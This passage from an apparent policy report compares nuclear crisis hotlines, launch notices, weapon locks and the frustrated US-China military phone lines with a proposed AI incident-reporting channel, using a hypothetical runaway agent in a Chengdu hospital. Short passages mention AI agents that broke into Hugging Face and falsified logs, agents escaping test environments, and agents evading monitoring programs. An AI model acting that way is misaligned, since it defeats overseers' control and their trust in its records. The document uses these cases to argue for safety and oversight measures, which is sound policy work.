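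On 10 June, as Israeli troops advanced into Syria, Kosygin used the hotline to threaten action, including military action, if Israel did not stop. Johnson replied within about an hour that he was pressing Israel to cease fire. He also moved American warships towards the Syrian coast without mentioning it in his reply. He expected the crews of the Soviet ships to notice.

The hotline mattered less in the war of October 1973. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used it on 23 October to complain to Richard Nixon that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. The following night he sent his most alarming message, warning that the Soviet Union might send troops to the region on its own. Instead of the hotline, he used the Soviet ambassador, who read the message over the telephone to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. American forces around the world went on higher alert within hours. Leaders evidently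 don't always choose the hotline for their most serious messages, even when it works.

### From the hotline to duty officers

Between these wars, in September 1971, the two governments signed an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war, which set out some things they had to tell each other. Each must immediately notify the other of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The country that owns the weapon must also try to make it harmless. Each must report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could lead to war. Each must also give notice of planned missile launches that will go beyond its territory in the other's direction. The two sides are to use the hotline for urgent messages.

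The accident clause is close to what an AI incident agreement would need. It covers weapons that escape their owner's control and requires a government to report before it knows the cause. The Chengdu version might oblige the United States to warn China about an AI agent loose in Chinese networks, and to help shut it down, without waiting for an investigation. But the 1971 negotiators could leave much unsaid because both sides knew roughly what a nuclear accident was, and there is no such shared understanding of an AI incident yet.

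The two navies already had to give more limited warnings under their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which requires them to issue public notices three to five days before doing anything on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, point out that such a notice gives the place and time of the danger without identifying it. A ship's captain can therefore avoid the area without learning what kind of missile will land there.

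In September 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow for exchanges too routine for their leaders. The centres exchanged their first message on 22 March 1988 and began formal operations on 1 April, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*. In May, at a summit in Moscow, the two sides signed a separate agreement that requires at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile is expected to land.

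*Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes how staff at the American centre keep the line open 24 hours a day, translate incoming messages at once and pass them to the agencies concerned. Officers follow written procedures and agreed formats, which settle details such as forms of address in advance. The centre now exchanges messages with Russia and more than 50 other partners, including a few about cyber incidents. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, Washington and Moscow had exchanged more than 25,000 notices by early 2023. Most dealt with routine events, such as a missile leaving a base for maintenance.

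### What survived New START

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and stopped sending most of the treaty's notices. The United States stopped sending its own that June. Both countries kept notifying each other of missile launches because the separate 1988 agreement also required it.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026), Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, but the United States never formally answered. A month later, the United States tested a Minuteman III intercontinental missile. When a reporter asked the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, whether Moscow had received notice, he replied that the 1988 launch notification agreement "is working" (B92, *Moscow admits*). The two countries were still carrying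 it out in August, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026).

Launch notices have probably lasted because they help both sides and reveal little. Igor Korotchenko, a Russian military analyst, told TASS that a notice lets the crews of warning systems track a test calmly instead of wondering whether it is an attack. The other side's satellites and radars would detect the missile even without a notice. New START's notices about the movement and condition of individual missiles revealed more, and they have stopped.

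Alberque and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a wider set of agreements. They find that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries have lasted, while broad and intrusive schemes have often failed. Washington and Moscow planned a joint centre for sharing data on missile launches and a more demanding system of notices before and after each launch. Both plans failed amid distrust and disputes over missile defence.

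### Missiles and AI agents

Missile launches are unusually easy to report. Both governments own their long-range missiles, plan each test weeks ahead and can watch the other side's tests from space. A false notice would be pointless because the receiver would soon see the launch itself. AI incidents are harder to report because they begin in companies, nobody plans them, and the other government may never find out about one that ends inside a company's test environment. Washington could keep quiet about such an incident with little fear of discovery, and Beijing couldn't tell whether silence meant that nothing had happened.

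The agreed formats also took decades to develop. The 1971 agreement came eight years after the hotline, the notification centres followed sixteen years later, and later arms treaties kept adding to the list of notices. The negotiators were describing missiles that changed slowly. People negotiating over AI agents might spend three years agreeing on a form and find that half its questions no longer made sense.

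Routine notices, however, do not require trust. American officers didn't have to believe the Soviet government was honest to use a launch notice, because they could compare it with their own radar. The officer who sends a notice doesn't have to decide whether the other side deserves the information. A form for AI incidents could work the same way, and proposals for such forms usually start with a few plain facts.

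I think the reply succeeds for accidents that cross the border. Staff at the Chengdu hospital can see that their computers are down, and if the American alert lists the affected machines and the time the agents arrived, they can check both within minutes. The reply is much weaker for test results and for accidents that stay inside a laboratory. Chinese officials would have nothing to compare these reports with, so they would be relying on American honesty however neat the form was.

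China has also been reluctant to exchange notices with the United States even about missile launches. According to Alberque and colleagues, Beijing has resisted a formal agreement because it worries about the security of its operations and about American intelligence gathering. In 2024 it did notify Washington and others before testing an intercontinental missile over the Pacific. In July 2026 it tested a submarine-launched missile there, and the State Department complained that China had given only a few hours' notice and too little detail. The following month the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches. China's ambassador dismissed their statement as "political" and said that China's earlier notices had been voluntary.

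China does not object to launch notices in principle. It has had a launch notification agreement with Russia since 2009, and in 2021 Russia's parliament extended it until 2030, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's *Ballistic missile launch notification agreement entered into force*. But if China hesitates to tell the United States about a missile that American satellites will track from the moment it leaves the water, it will probably be slower to report a runaway AI agent that the satellites can't see.

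### The five questions

Duty officers at the nuclear notification centres could lawfully send a notice without a new disclosure decision each time a missile left its base, because negotiators had already decided what each notice would contain. A president writing on the hotline could release most secrets himself. American and Chinese officials could also clear the contents of an AI alert in advance. Evidence would be much harder to clear in advance, since nobody knows beforehand what an agent's logs will contain.

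Both channels have delivered messages in time. Johnson and Kosygin usually needed an hour or two to exchange views over the hotline, which was fast enough for a war fought with tanks and ships. The notification centres receive launch notices at least a day before the launch. In both cases the government itself had the information to send, but if an AI agent escaped, a company would know first.

*Did anyone answer?* Someone nearly always answered on these links, thanks to permanent staff and constant practice. But an answer from the duty officer doesn't guarantee that the warning reaches the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar crews saw a research rocket rising from Norway and thought it might be an American missile. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch weeks before, but nobody had told the crews, and Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open before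 the rocket fell into the sea. An alert about Chengdu would likewise have to get from an office in Beijing to whoever can unplug the hospital's machines.

Each side mostly believed what the other told it when it could see the planes or the missile for itself. Washington and Moscow had spent large sums on satellites and radars to watch each other, and they would have kept watching without any agreement. Neither the United States nor China has anything comparable for following AI agents inside the other's companies.

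The launch notices have so far continued through the collapse of the Soviet Union, the invasion of Ukraine and the end of New START. They had their own agreement and staff, and neither side gained anything by stopping them. An AI incident agreement would have a better chance of surviving a crisis over Taiwan if the United States and China signed it separately from any trade deal and limited it to a few facts that the other side could soon check.

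## Sharing nuclear safety technology with rivals

After an escape like the one in Chengdu, Chinese engineers would want to know how to prevent another, and an American company might already have a method. Launch notices are a weak precedent for whether the company could share it, because they describe events rather than how something works. The closest nuclear precedent involves a lock for nuclear weapons.

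### A code for every bomb

A permissive action link (PAL) is a switch that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Without one, a thief or rebellious officer who gets hold of a weapon may be able to set it off. Some American generals took the danger from officers seriously. Horace Wade, who served under the commander of the American bomber and missile force, later said he used to worry that the commander could launch the force himself under certain conditions.

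The earliest PALs were little more than combination locks with three numbers. Some blocked a circuit and others kept people away from the control panel. A later version used five numbers so that two people could each hold half the code. Engineers then built electrical switches that allowed only a few attempts. The most elaborate American type has a twelve-digit code and disables the weapon after repeated wrong guesses. Designers also moved parts of the lock deep inside the weapon, where a thief can't easily cut them out.

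In June 1962, Kennedy decided to buy such devices for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied troops held them, according to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Many of these weapons were in allied countries whose governments or armies might try to use them. The American military had resisted the locks for years because a jammed switch or a missing code could make a weapon useless in a war.

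Locks on American weapons could not stop a Soviet officer from firing a Soviet missile, so the United States had a selfish reason to want the Soviet Union to have locks too. In the early 1960s, American officials were willing to discuss the principle that a weapon can be made to require a code held higher up the chain of command. They withheld the detailed designs, which are still classified. In 1971 the United States offered the Soviet Union the technology, and the Soviet Union developed a similar system. It is hard to say how much Soviet engineers owed to the Americans, since they could easily have thought of a combination lock themselves.

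A government that gives its rival a safety method also can't make the rival use it. Bruce Blair, an American nuclear safety expert, said that the Air Force set the lock codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, and that launch crews had to confirm this setting until 1977. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a missile, which doesn't quite contradict him. If Blair was right, the country that invented the lock left it open for years because its commanders cared more about firing quickly.

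### The requests from China and Pakistan

Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982 as a private citizen. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links (PALs), which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and he took the request back to Washington. The Energy Department refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, writes that Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

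The legal argument against giving China warhead locks looks weak. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons, or control of them, to anyone, and from helping countries without nuclear weapons make them. It defines nuclear powers as countries that tested a weapon before 1967, and China tested one in 1964. A lock for an existing Chinese warhead would have fallen under neither ban, at least on a plain reading. The American rules on Restricted Data were probably a bigger obstacle.

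China asked again in the early 1990s. This time the Clinton administration refused because it believed answering would reveal too much about how American weapons were designed.

The treaty treats Pakistan as a country without nuclear weapons because Pakistan first tested openly in 1998. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials considered giving it PALs but decided that the law did not permit this. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Washington had instead spent about $100 million on a secret programme that supplied helicopters, night-vision equipment, nuclear detectors and training for guards. Pakistani officials also feared that American PALs would contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let Washington disable their weapons. American officials believed that Pakistan later developed its own version.

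In the early 1970s, American scientists found a way around the legal limits with France, an ally. French scientists described their work on weapon locks, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track, a practice called "negative guidance". The Americans never handed over a design, but someone who is told often enough which approaches are wrong can work out much of the design. Telling a Chinese AI developer which answers about weapons to block would leak information in the same way.

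### When an idea is enough

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, tried to explain why some rivals receive safety help and others do not. He compared cases in which the United States helped, or failed to help, the Soviet Union, Russia and China with nuclear safety and security. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI researchers have taken from nuclear history, highlights two factors from his findings, the complexity of the technology and the level of trust between the two sides.

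If a technology is simple, a government can share the general idea and keep everything else secret. Soviet engineers who heard that a weapon could require a code knew enough to start work. Sharing a complex technology requires specialists on both sides to work closely together, and each side then risks revealing things it wants to hide. For example, to explain how to install a modern permissive action link (PAL) so that nobody can bypass the lock, an engineer has to discuss which parts of the warhead must work for it to explode, and in what order. The recipient would also have to describe its own warhead, or the advice might not fit.

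Ding's argument explains why Washington was more willing to discuss locks with Moscow in 1962 than with Beijing in the early 1990s, even though the Soviet Union was a far more dangerous enemy. Friendliness alone can't explain this. Offering China only the simple idea would not have helped, because the Chinese specialists already had it when they asked for PALs. They could only have gained details from the Americans, and those details would have revealed the design.

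AI safety may be in a similar position. Chinese engineers can already read the general ideas in published research, so Chinese officials would probably ask early on for the parts American companies have kept private.

### Scientists in Beijing and Los Alamos

The longest attempt at close technical contact between American and Chinese nuclear weapons specialists grew out of scientific visits that began in the 1970s. Hecker took part in it and argues strongly for it, so his account is unlikely to be neutral, but he is frank about how much each side hoped to learn about the other. At Lop Nur, Agnew picked up rock samples and gave them to colleagues at Los Alamos to analyse. Three of the five Americans who toured the site in 1990 worked in intelligence analysis, and their Chinese hosts knew it.

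In October 1994, Hecker led a delegation to the China Academy of Engineering Physics in Mianyang, which designs China's nuclear weapons. He had already warned Washington that Chinese warheads seemed to depend on careful handling for their safety. They apparently lacked "one-point safety", a design that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive inside accidentally detonates at one point. His hosts wanted to collaborate on weapons safety and basic science. While he was there, the academy tested a nuclear weapon at Lop Nur without telling him.

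The State Department had approved an exchange that July but limited it to narrower subjects, mainly preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and guarding nuclear material. Officials from six parts of the government supervised the American laboratories. The two sides held workshops from 1996 and began joint projects in 1997. They worked on ways to protect and account for nuclear material, and on technology for verifying arms control agreements. They also discussed export controls.

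Their most important joint event was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998. American and Chinese specialists showed Chinese officials and managers how to combine different technologies into one system for protecting nuclear material. They held it at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian body, so no one had to reveal a warhead. A similar problem with the Moscow hotline had been solved by using a Norwegian cipher machine.

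But the specialists in Mianyang had less use for the subjects Washington allowed, which were the ones that revealed the least. Hu Side, who had led the academy, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related matters.

### The Cox Report

In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, an advanced warhead for American submarine missiles. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman, to investigate the transfer of American missile and space technology to China. That October the committee extended its investigation to the nuclear laboratories. Its classified report of January 1999, known as the Cox Report, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear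 weapons.

The New York Times reported in March 1999 that the FBI suspected a scientist at Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him for his treatment. Hecker thinks this charge understated how badly Lee had broken the security rules.

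An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed in April 1999 that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its later work. The panel thought Chinese designers had more likely used the information to guide their own designs than to copy American ones. It also urged the government to weigh the possible benefits of contact between the laboratories, such as improved weapons safety. Scholars at Stanford University found factual errors in the Cox Report and called some of its conclusions unwarranted.

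The informant delivered the W88 information before the workshops and joint projects began, so they can't have been its source. The exchange ended anyway, as American officials and members of Congress discouraged contact and the Chinese government cut off the American weapons laboratories.

By late 2003 the Bush administration wanted to resume the exchange. General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's nuclear weapons research, asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Linton Brooks, who headed the NNSA, could get his colleagues to accept the word "legal" but not the claim that the cooperation had benefited the United States. The weapons laboratories never resumed the exchange. According to Hu, the Cox Report had hurt both him and Qian personally, because many Chinese people believed it and concluded that the country's celebrated weapons scientists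 had copied the Americans.

Chinese weapons scientists meanwhile kept working with Russia's weapons laboratories, mostly on weapons-relevant science. Hecker suspected in 1994 that Russia might already have helped China with PALs. If so, the American refusals had excluded Washington from the discussions but had not prevented China from getting the technology.

An AI exchange could end the same way, especially since espionage allegations already strain relations over AI in 2026. American engineers might spend a year showing Chinese colleagues how to monitor AI agents, and then a company might discover that someone had stolen its model. Even if the thief had no connection to the exchange, the engineers would have to explain to Congress why they had been helping China.

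### Which AI methods could travel as ideas

Some AI safety methods resemble the early lock. The agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs, so one simple precaution is to keep a second set on a machine that the agents can't reach. Another is to require two people's approval before an agent connects to anything outside its test environment. An American official could explain either precaution to a Chinese counterpart in a minute without mentioning a particular model, and Chinese engineers could build their own version.

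Other methods need the close contact that Ding describes. Suppose a company has a program that monitors an agent and stops it when it strays from its task. The company can easily explain the general idea, but the program's value depends on how often it fails to catch a straying agent, which the company learns by testing it against its own strongest agents. To help a Chinese laboratory get the same performance, American engineers would have to discuss what those agents can do and how they usually evade the program. The Chinese laboratory would have to be just as open about its own agents. Methods for reading a model's internal workings, or for training it to obey instructions, are likely to raise the same problem whenever they have to be adapted to a particular model.

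*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* applies Ding's findings to proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI". A simple version would make an agent wait for a code before taking a dangerous step. A company that runs the model on its own servers could enforce this fairly easily. With an open-weight model, anyone who has the files can change the software around it and remove the lock. To prevent that, engineers would have to build the lock into the model or the chips, and they could hardly explain the lock without explaining the model or the chips too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers more broadly which safety topics rivals could work on together.

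The 1998 demonstration suggests a partial solution. American and Chinese engineers could compare methods without revealing anything either government wants to keep secret if they tested a monitoring program together on a published open-weight model. They would learn less than from a test on their strongest systems, and a program that works on an older open model may fail on a newer one.

### Safer weapons are easier to use

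Many officials would object that safety help makes a rival stronger, and the history of PALs gives them a good example. Once American weapons had these locks, Washington could spread the weapons more widely across Europe without losing control of them. Hecker, drawing on a history by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, says China's last nuclear tests, between 1992 and 1996, produced warheads that were safer but also smaller and lighter, which suits missiles that carry several. An American who had helped make those warheads safer might well have helped make them smaller and lighter too.

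Contact that looks harmless can also teach a rival a lot. Hecker believes that China wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than it wanted particular secrets, because such knowledge lasts longer. He found primitive facilities in Mianyang in 1994, and he now judges China competitive in most of the technologies for maintaining warheads without testing them. He still thinks cooperation was right, and most of this progress came after the exchange ended. But a sceptic could use his account to argue that even the visits to unclassified laboratories helped China build better weapons.

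The objection to sharing AI safety technology is that a government that trusts its AI agents to stop when told will give them more to do, including in its armed forces. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, argues, however, that safety research is separate from performance research, so countries can cooperate on security while restricting what makes models more capable. It notes that companies are often willing to publish their work on evaluating models and on tracing where AI-generated content came from.

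The reply works well for those two kinds of research and for simple precautions such as the second set of logs, but badly for training methods that make an agent more reliable and therefore more useful. A government also has to weigh the harm it expects from a rival's accident against the harm from a stronger rival. In 1962 an unauthorised launch could have killed millions of people, and Moscow already had plenty of usable weapons, so better locks added little to the danger. AI accidents have so far done much less damage, and Washington still believes it has a lead that it could lose. The objection is therefore stronger for AI today than for nuclear locks then, though one very destructive escape could change that.

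### The five questions for a safety method

American officials could lawfully describe the principle behind a nuclear weapon lock, but they decided that the law barred them from helping China or Pakistan build one. Export rules make a similar distinction for AI methods, based on whether the methods have been published.

A safety method has to reach the other country before an accident happens, which usually leaves months or years to share it, but even that was not enough time in China's case. Twelve years after Agnew brought back the request for PALs, scientists at Los Alamos were still guessing whether China had them. The laboratory exchange took almost four years to go from State Department approval to the demonstration in Beijing.

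Both sides contributed to the exchange, but not equally. Chinese scientists let Americans into places that no Westerner had seen before. When the Chinese scientists asked in 1994 to visit the Nevada Test Site in return, the US Energy Department refused.

A recipient needs less trust in the sender to use a method than to act on a warning, because it can test the method itself. Finished equipment requires more trust than a method, as Pakistan's fear of a kill switch shows. A Chinese ministry would surely have the same fear about American monitoring software and would want to read the code before running it.

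Shared ideas also survive a political break, because nobody can take them back. The exchange between the weapons laboratories ended within months of the Cox Report, but cooperation through civilian institutes fared better. American laboratories held another demonstration at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in 2005 and helped to secure radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. In 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, reports that strategic competition has since derailed the official work (NTI, 2026), but experts from both countries met at the centre in an unofficial capacity in July 2026. An AI exchange between civilian institutes would probably recover from a scandal sooner than one between security agencies, but it would have less to offer on cyberattacks, which are the NSA's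 responsibility in the United States.

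## US-China military phone lines that went unanswered

American and Chinese weapons scientists largely lost touch after 1999. The two countries' political and military leaders have gained more ways to reach each other since then, but Beijing has often refused to use them when relations worsened.

The oldest line connects the two countries' leaders. The American and Chinese foreign ministers announced it in April 1998, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). A year later, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington said it was a mistake, but China's leader, Jiang Zemin, refused to take Bill Clinton's call for several days.

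The two defence ministers had also signed a maritime consultation agreement in January 1998. Under it, officers usually meet twice a year to discuss how their ships and aircraft can avoid accidents, according to UDN's *與川習會同時 美中舉行海上軍事安全磋商* (2026). These periodic talks are little help to anyone who needs an answer within the hour.

The Defense Telephone Link, agreed in February 2008, connects the US and Chinese defence chiefs. Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries* reports that it took years of talks and a direct appeal from George W. Bush to Hu Jintao. One capital requests a call between senior officials, and if the other accepts, they speak on an encrypted line, according to The Standard. In 2015 the two sides added video calls. They also have an agreed procedure for sending crisis notices over the link. One of its aims, according to the text published by the USC U.S.-China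 Institute, is to keep a crisis from harming the overall relationship. Pacific Forum (2022) found that officials used the link regularly but only for routine business.

Regional commanders talk to each other less often. Around the start of September 2026, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, met General Yang Zhibin, whose command covers the Taiwan Strait. It was the first in-person meeting at that level in two years, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

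### The collision off Hainan

At 9:07 a.m. on Sunday 1 April 2001, a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 65 miles off China's Hainan island. The fighter crashed and its pilot, Wang Wei, was lost. The damaged EP-3 landed at a Chinese base 26 minutes later, and China detained its crew of 24 for 11 days. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) gives a detailed chronology.

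The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, sought a meeting at the Chinese foreign ministry as soon as he heard. An American diplomat later recalled, in an interview published by the oral history archive ADST (2016), that nobody was there. No one in the senior leadership seemed to be available either, and the ministry apparently had no office open around the clock. The embassy later learned that Jiang and most of the other leaders had been out planting trees for Arbor Day.

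Prueher waited 12 hours for a response, according to Freeman and McFarland, while Pacific Forum says the silence lasted 24 hours. Beijing issued its first public statement, blaming the American plane, about 13 hours after the collision, which fits the shorter figure better.

Neither president used the leaders' line. Bush appealed to Beijing in a public statement from the White House on 2 April. The American defence attaché, Brigadier General Neal Sealock, first saw the crew around midnight on 3 April, more than 60 hours after they landed. By then Jiang had demanded that the United States accept full responsibility and stop its surveillance flights along the Chinese coast. On 4 April he also demanded an apology, then left for a tour of Latin America.

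Letters eventually broke the deadlock. The Congressional Research Service places the apparent turning point on the evening of 4 April, when Secretary of State Colin Powell sent a letter through the Chinese ambassador to Vice Premier Qian Qichen, whom he had met in Washington two weeks earlier. On 11 April, Prueher wrote in *Amb. Prueher to Foreign Minister Tang (EP-3 Incident), 2001* that the Americans were "very sorry" for the loss suffered by the Chinese people and the pilot's family. This wording allowed Beijing to present the letter as an apology and Washington to say it had admitted no fault.

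The American Foreign Policy Council argues that officials in Washington drew the wrong lesson by deciding they needed faster, more reliable lines, when the problem was that nobody had answered. That criticism is only partly fair, because a permanently staffed office in Beijing would have helped Prueher on that first Sunday but would not have freed the crew while Jiang was still demanding an apology.

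### Pelosi's visit and the balloon

Beijing's refusal to talk was more deliberate in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, tried to reach their Chinese counterparts and failed. Beijing cancelled military talks and, according to UA.News, suspended the hotline. Austin still met the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, in Cambodia that November.

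A few months later, a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. An American fighter shot it down on 4 February 2023, and the Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Austin and Wei. China declined, according to Philstar's *China refused call with Pentagon chief on day of balloon downing* (2023). CNN (2023) reported that the Chinese government said the craft was a weather balloon blown off course and had offered a rare expression of regret.

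On 9 February, Chinese defence ministry spokesman Tan Kefei said the ministry had declined the call because America's "irresponsible and erroneous" use of force had not created a proper atmosphere for talks between the two militaries, according to a Xinhua report quoted by The Washington Times (2023). The American request had reached the right ministry, which turned it down, although people often describe the call as unanswered. According to Freeman and McFarland, Washington had understood that the two sides set up the Defense Telephone Link for just this sort of situation.

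Joe Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts when they met in California in November 2023, 15 months after Pelosi's visit and nine months after the refused call. UA.News reports that the two sides made only limited use of the line after it was restored.

### Why Beijing stays silent

The calls went unanswered partly because of how Chinese leaders make decisions. Freeman and McFarland describe a system built to pass information down rather than up. Officials below the top leadership risk being accused of foreign influence if they talk to a foreign government during a crisis, so they wait for the leadership to settle on a response, which can take days. This fits the first hours of the EP-3 crisis and a 2016 incident in which a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone. The ship's crew acknowledged American radio messages asking for its return, then ignored them.

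US officials have not always known whom to call, either. In 2021 Chinese media complained that Austin had broken protocol by not asking to meet Wei, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). Austin had instead been trying to reach a more powerful general. China's defence minister has much less control over the armed forces than the American defence secretary does, so his agreeing to a call might not settle much.

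But waiting for orders can't explain the silence in 2022 or 2023, when Beijing had evidently made up its mind. Another explanation is that Beijing uses silence as leverage. Freeman and McFarland note that Chinese strategists have described crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain bargaining power. In 2001 China held the crew while it pressed for an apology, and in 2022 the suspension punished Washington for Pelosi's trip. The balloon case is less clear, because Tan asked for nothing in return for a call and China might have gained from giving its own account of the balloon.

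American specialists often add that Beijing dislikes the idea of safety lines. Michael Green, who advised two American presidents on Asia, told The Christian Science Monitor in *US-China conundrum* that China's military had never been interested in them. It is wary of anything that might encourage or normalise behaviour it considers provocative. American ships and aircraft patrol close to the Chinese coast, and a reliable phone line makes those patrols less dangerous for both sides. For a government that wants the patrols to stop, that is a drawback, because making them safer may encourage the United States to take more risks.

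Jiang's demand in 2001 that the surveillance flights end fits this explanation very well, but the balloon does not, because the intruding aircraft was Chinese. China also keeps attending the maritime talks, where officers discuss how to make encounters safer. Freeman and McFarland answer that Beijing values negotiating such arrangements as a way to repair relations but does not intend to rely on them in a crisis.

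Chinese scholars give reasons that Americans tend to leave out. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were evenly matched, while China is weaker than the United States and can't safely be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing puts its ability to retaliate and a high level of secrecy ahead of reassuring its rival. Chinese leaders also regard crisis lines as a distraction from what they see as the root problem, Washington's failure to respect China's political system and "core interests". Hu's argument probably applies to AI, where China is also behind.

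The lines have worked at least once. In autumn 2020, Chinese commanders feared that Trump might start a military crisis before the presidential election. Retired officers and other unofficial contacts passed these fears to the Pentagon, so Milley knew what to address when he used the Defense Telephone Link to assure his counterpart that this would not happen. Beijing also chose to communicate in 2024, when it gave notice of its missile test.

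In both cases, China could talk without having to accept American behaviour it was protesting against. Milley's call dealt with something Beijing feared, and the missile test was China's own. The need for permission from the top probably explains the first hours of silence in a crisis like the one in 2001. The longer silences began with political decisions, and meetings between leaders did more to end them than any telephone agreement.

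### Military contacts since the 2026 summits

Contacts have grown since then. At the September summit the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua. A joint working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that a Pentagon director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia led the American side and a senior colonel, the deputy head of a bureau, led the Chinese side. Both are suited to drafting a procedure, but neither is senior enough to decide what to say in a crisis.

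US and Chinese officers held the year's second round of maritime talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, overlapping with the Shenzhen summit. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that Xi called for crisis communication mechanisms when he met Trump and Putin in Shenzhen. The three leaders' joint declaration promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but did not mention a hotline.

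Washington now seems to be the slower party. Beijing proposed the memorandum and is eager to sign it, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much it should cover, according to Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of reporting by the South China Morning Post. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) gave no indication in early December that the memorandum was finished. China's eagerness conflicts with Green's view that its military has no interest in these channels. It fits better with the view of Freeman and McFarland, who would expect Beijing to negotiate willingly while relations are improving. Whether the new arrangements work will remain unknown until an incident tests them.

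### Who would answer an AI alert

An American government alert about the Chengdu hospital would need to reach someone allowed to act on it. He Lifeng, who leads the AI Dialogue for China, could surely get instructions to a hospital, but the person on duty at three in the morning will be a junior officer who, judging by the military record, may be afraid to reply.

One remedy is to make replying less of a commitment. Freeman and McFarland describe a proposal by Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks, for a text-only military line on which the receiver could acknowledge a message without formally answering it. That would suit an AI alert well, because the hospital's technicians need the warning before anyone in Beijing has decided what to say to Washington. The two governments could also authorise duty officers in advance to pass on such alerts.

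The subject of the message matters as much as the recipient's rank. Beijing has a reason to accept a warning that helps the hospital, as it did with Milley's call. But if Chinese officials have already concluded that the agents are an American attack, they may refuse a warning from the country they blame, as they refused Austin's call. An early warning has a better chance because it may arrive before Beijing has publicly blamed anyone, which took about 13 hours in 2001.

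The reverse case looks harder. If an agent from Hangzhou got into the hospital in Ohio, American officials would ask China for logs and an explanation. An admission could embarrass the Chinese leadership, and no duty officer could make it alone. Washington might wait days for an answer while the agent was still in the hospital's network.

### The five questions for the phone lines

Secrecy law does not seem to have stopped American officials from making these calls. Chinese officials needed their leadership's permission, which had much the same effect as a secrecy rule, even when the message contained no secrets.

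The Americans also tried to make contact within hours in both 2001 and 2023. The Chinese side was slower, and did not tell Washington that the EP-3's crew were safe until American representatives asked.

Chinese officials usually answered routine calls, but in the crises of 2001, 2022 and 2023 they stayed silent or refused.

It is hard to judge from so few conversations whether each side believed the other. Milley's assurance in 2020 that the United States would not attack apparently calmed his Chinese counterpart, who soon saw that no attack came. Evidence helped less in 2001, when American officials released photographs and details of earlier risky flights by the lost Chinese pilot, and Qian reportedly asked for an apology again the next day.

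The lines' greatest weakness was that they did not survive political breaks, because Beijing tended to withdraw military contact when it was angry. Quieter contacts have lasted longer. In the 1950s the two governments did not recognise each other and the United States repeatedly threatened China with nuclear weapons, yet they began regular talks and kept them going until Henry Kissinger's visit in 1971. Freeman and McFarland note that the talks may have been little more than organised shouting matches, but credit them with lowering the risk of war at several decisive moments. An AI incident office would have a better chance of lasting if its staff exchanged routine messages every week and neither president had much reason to mention it.

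## Cyber hotlines with Russia and China

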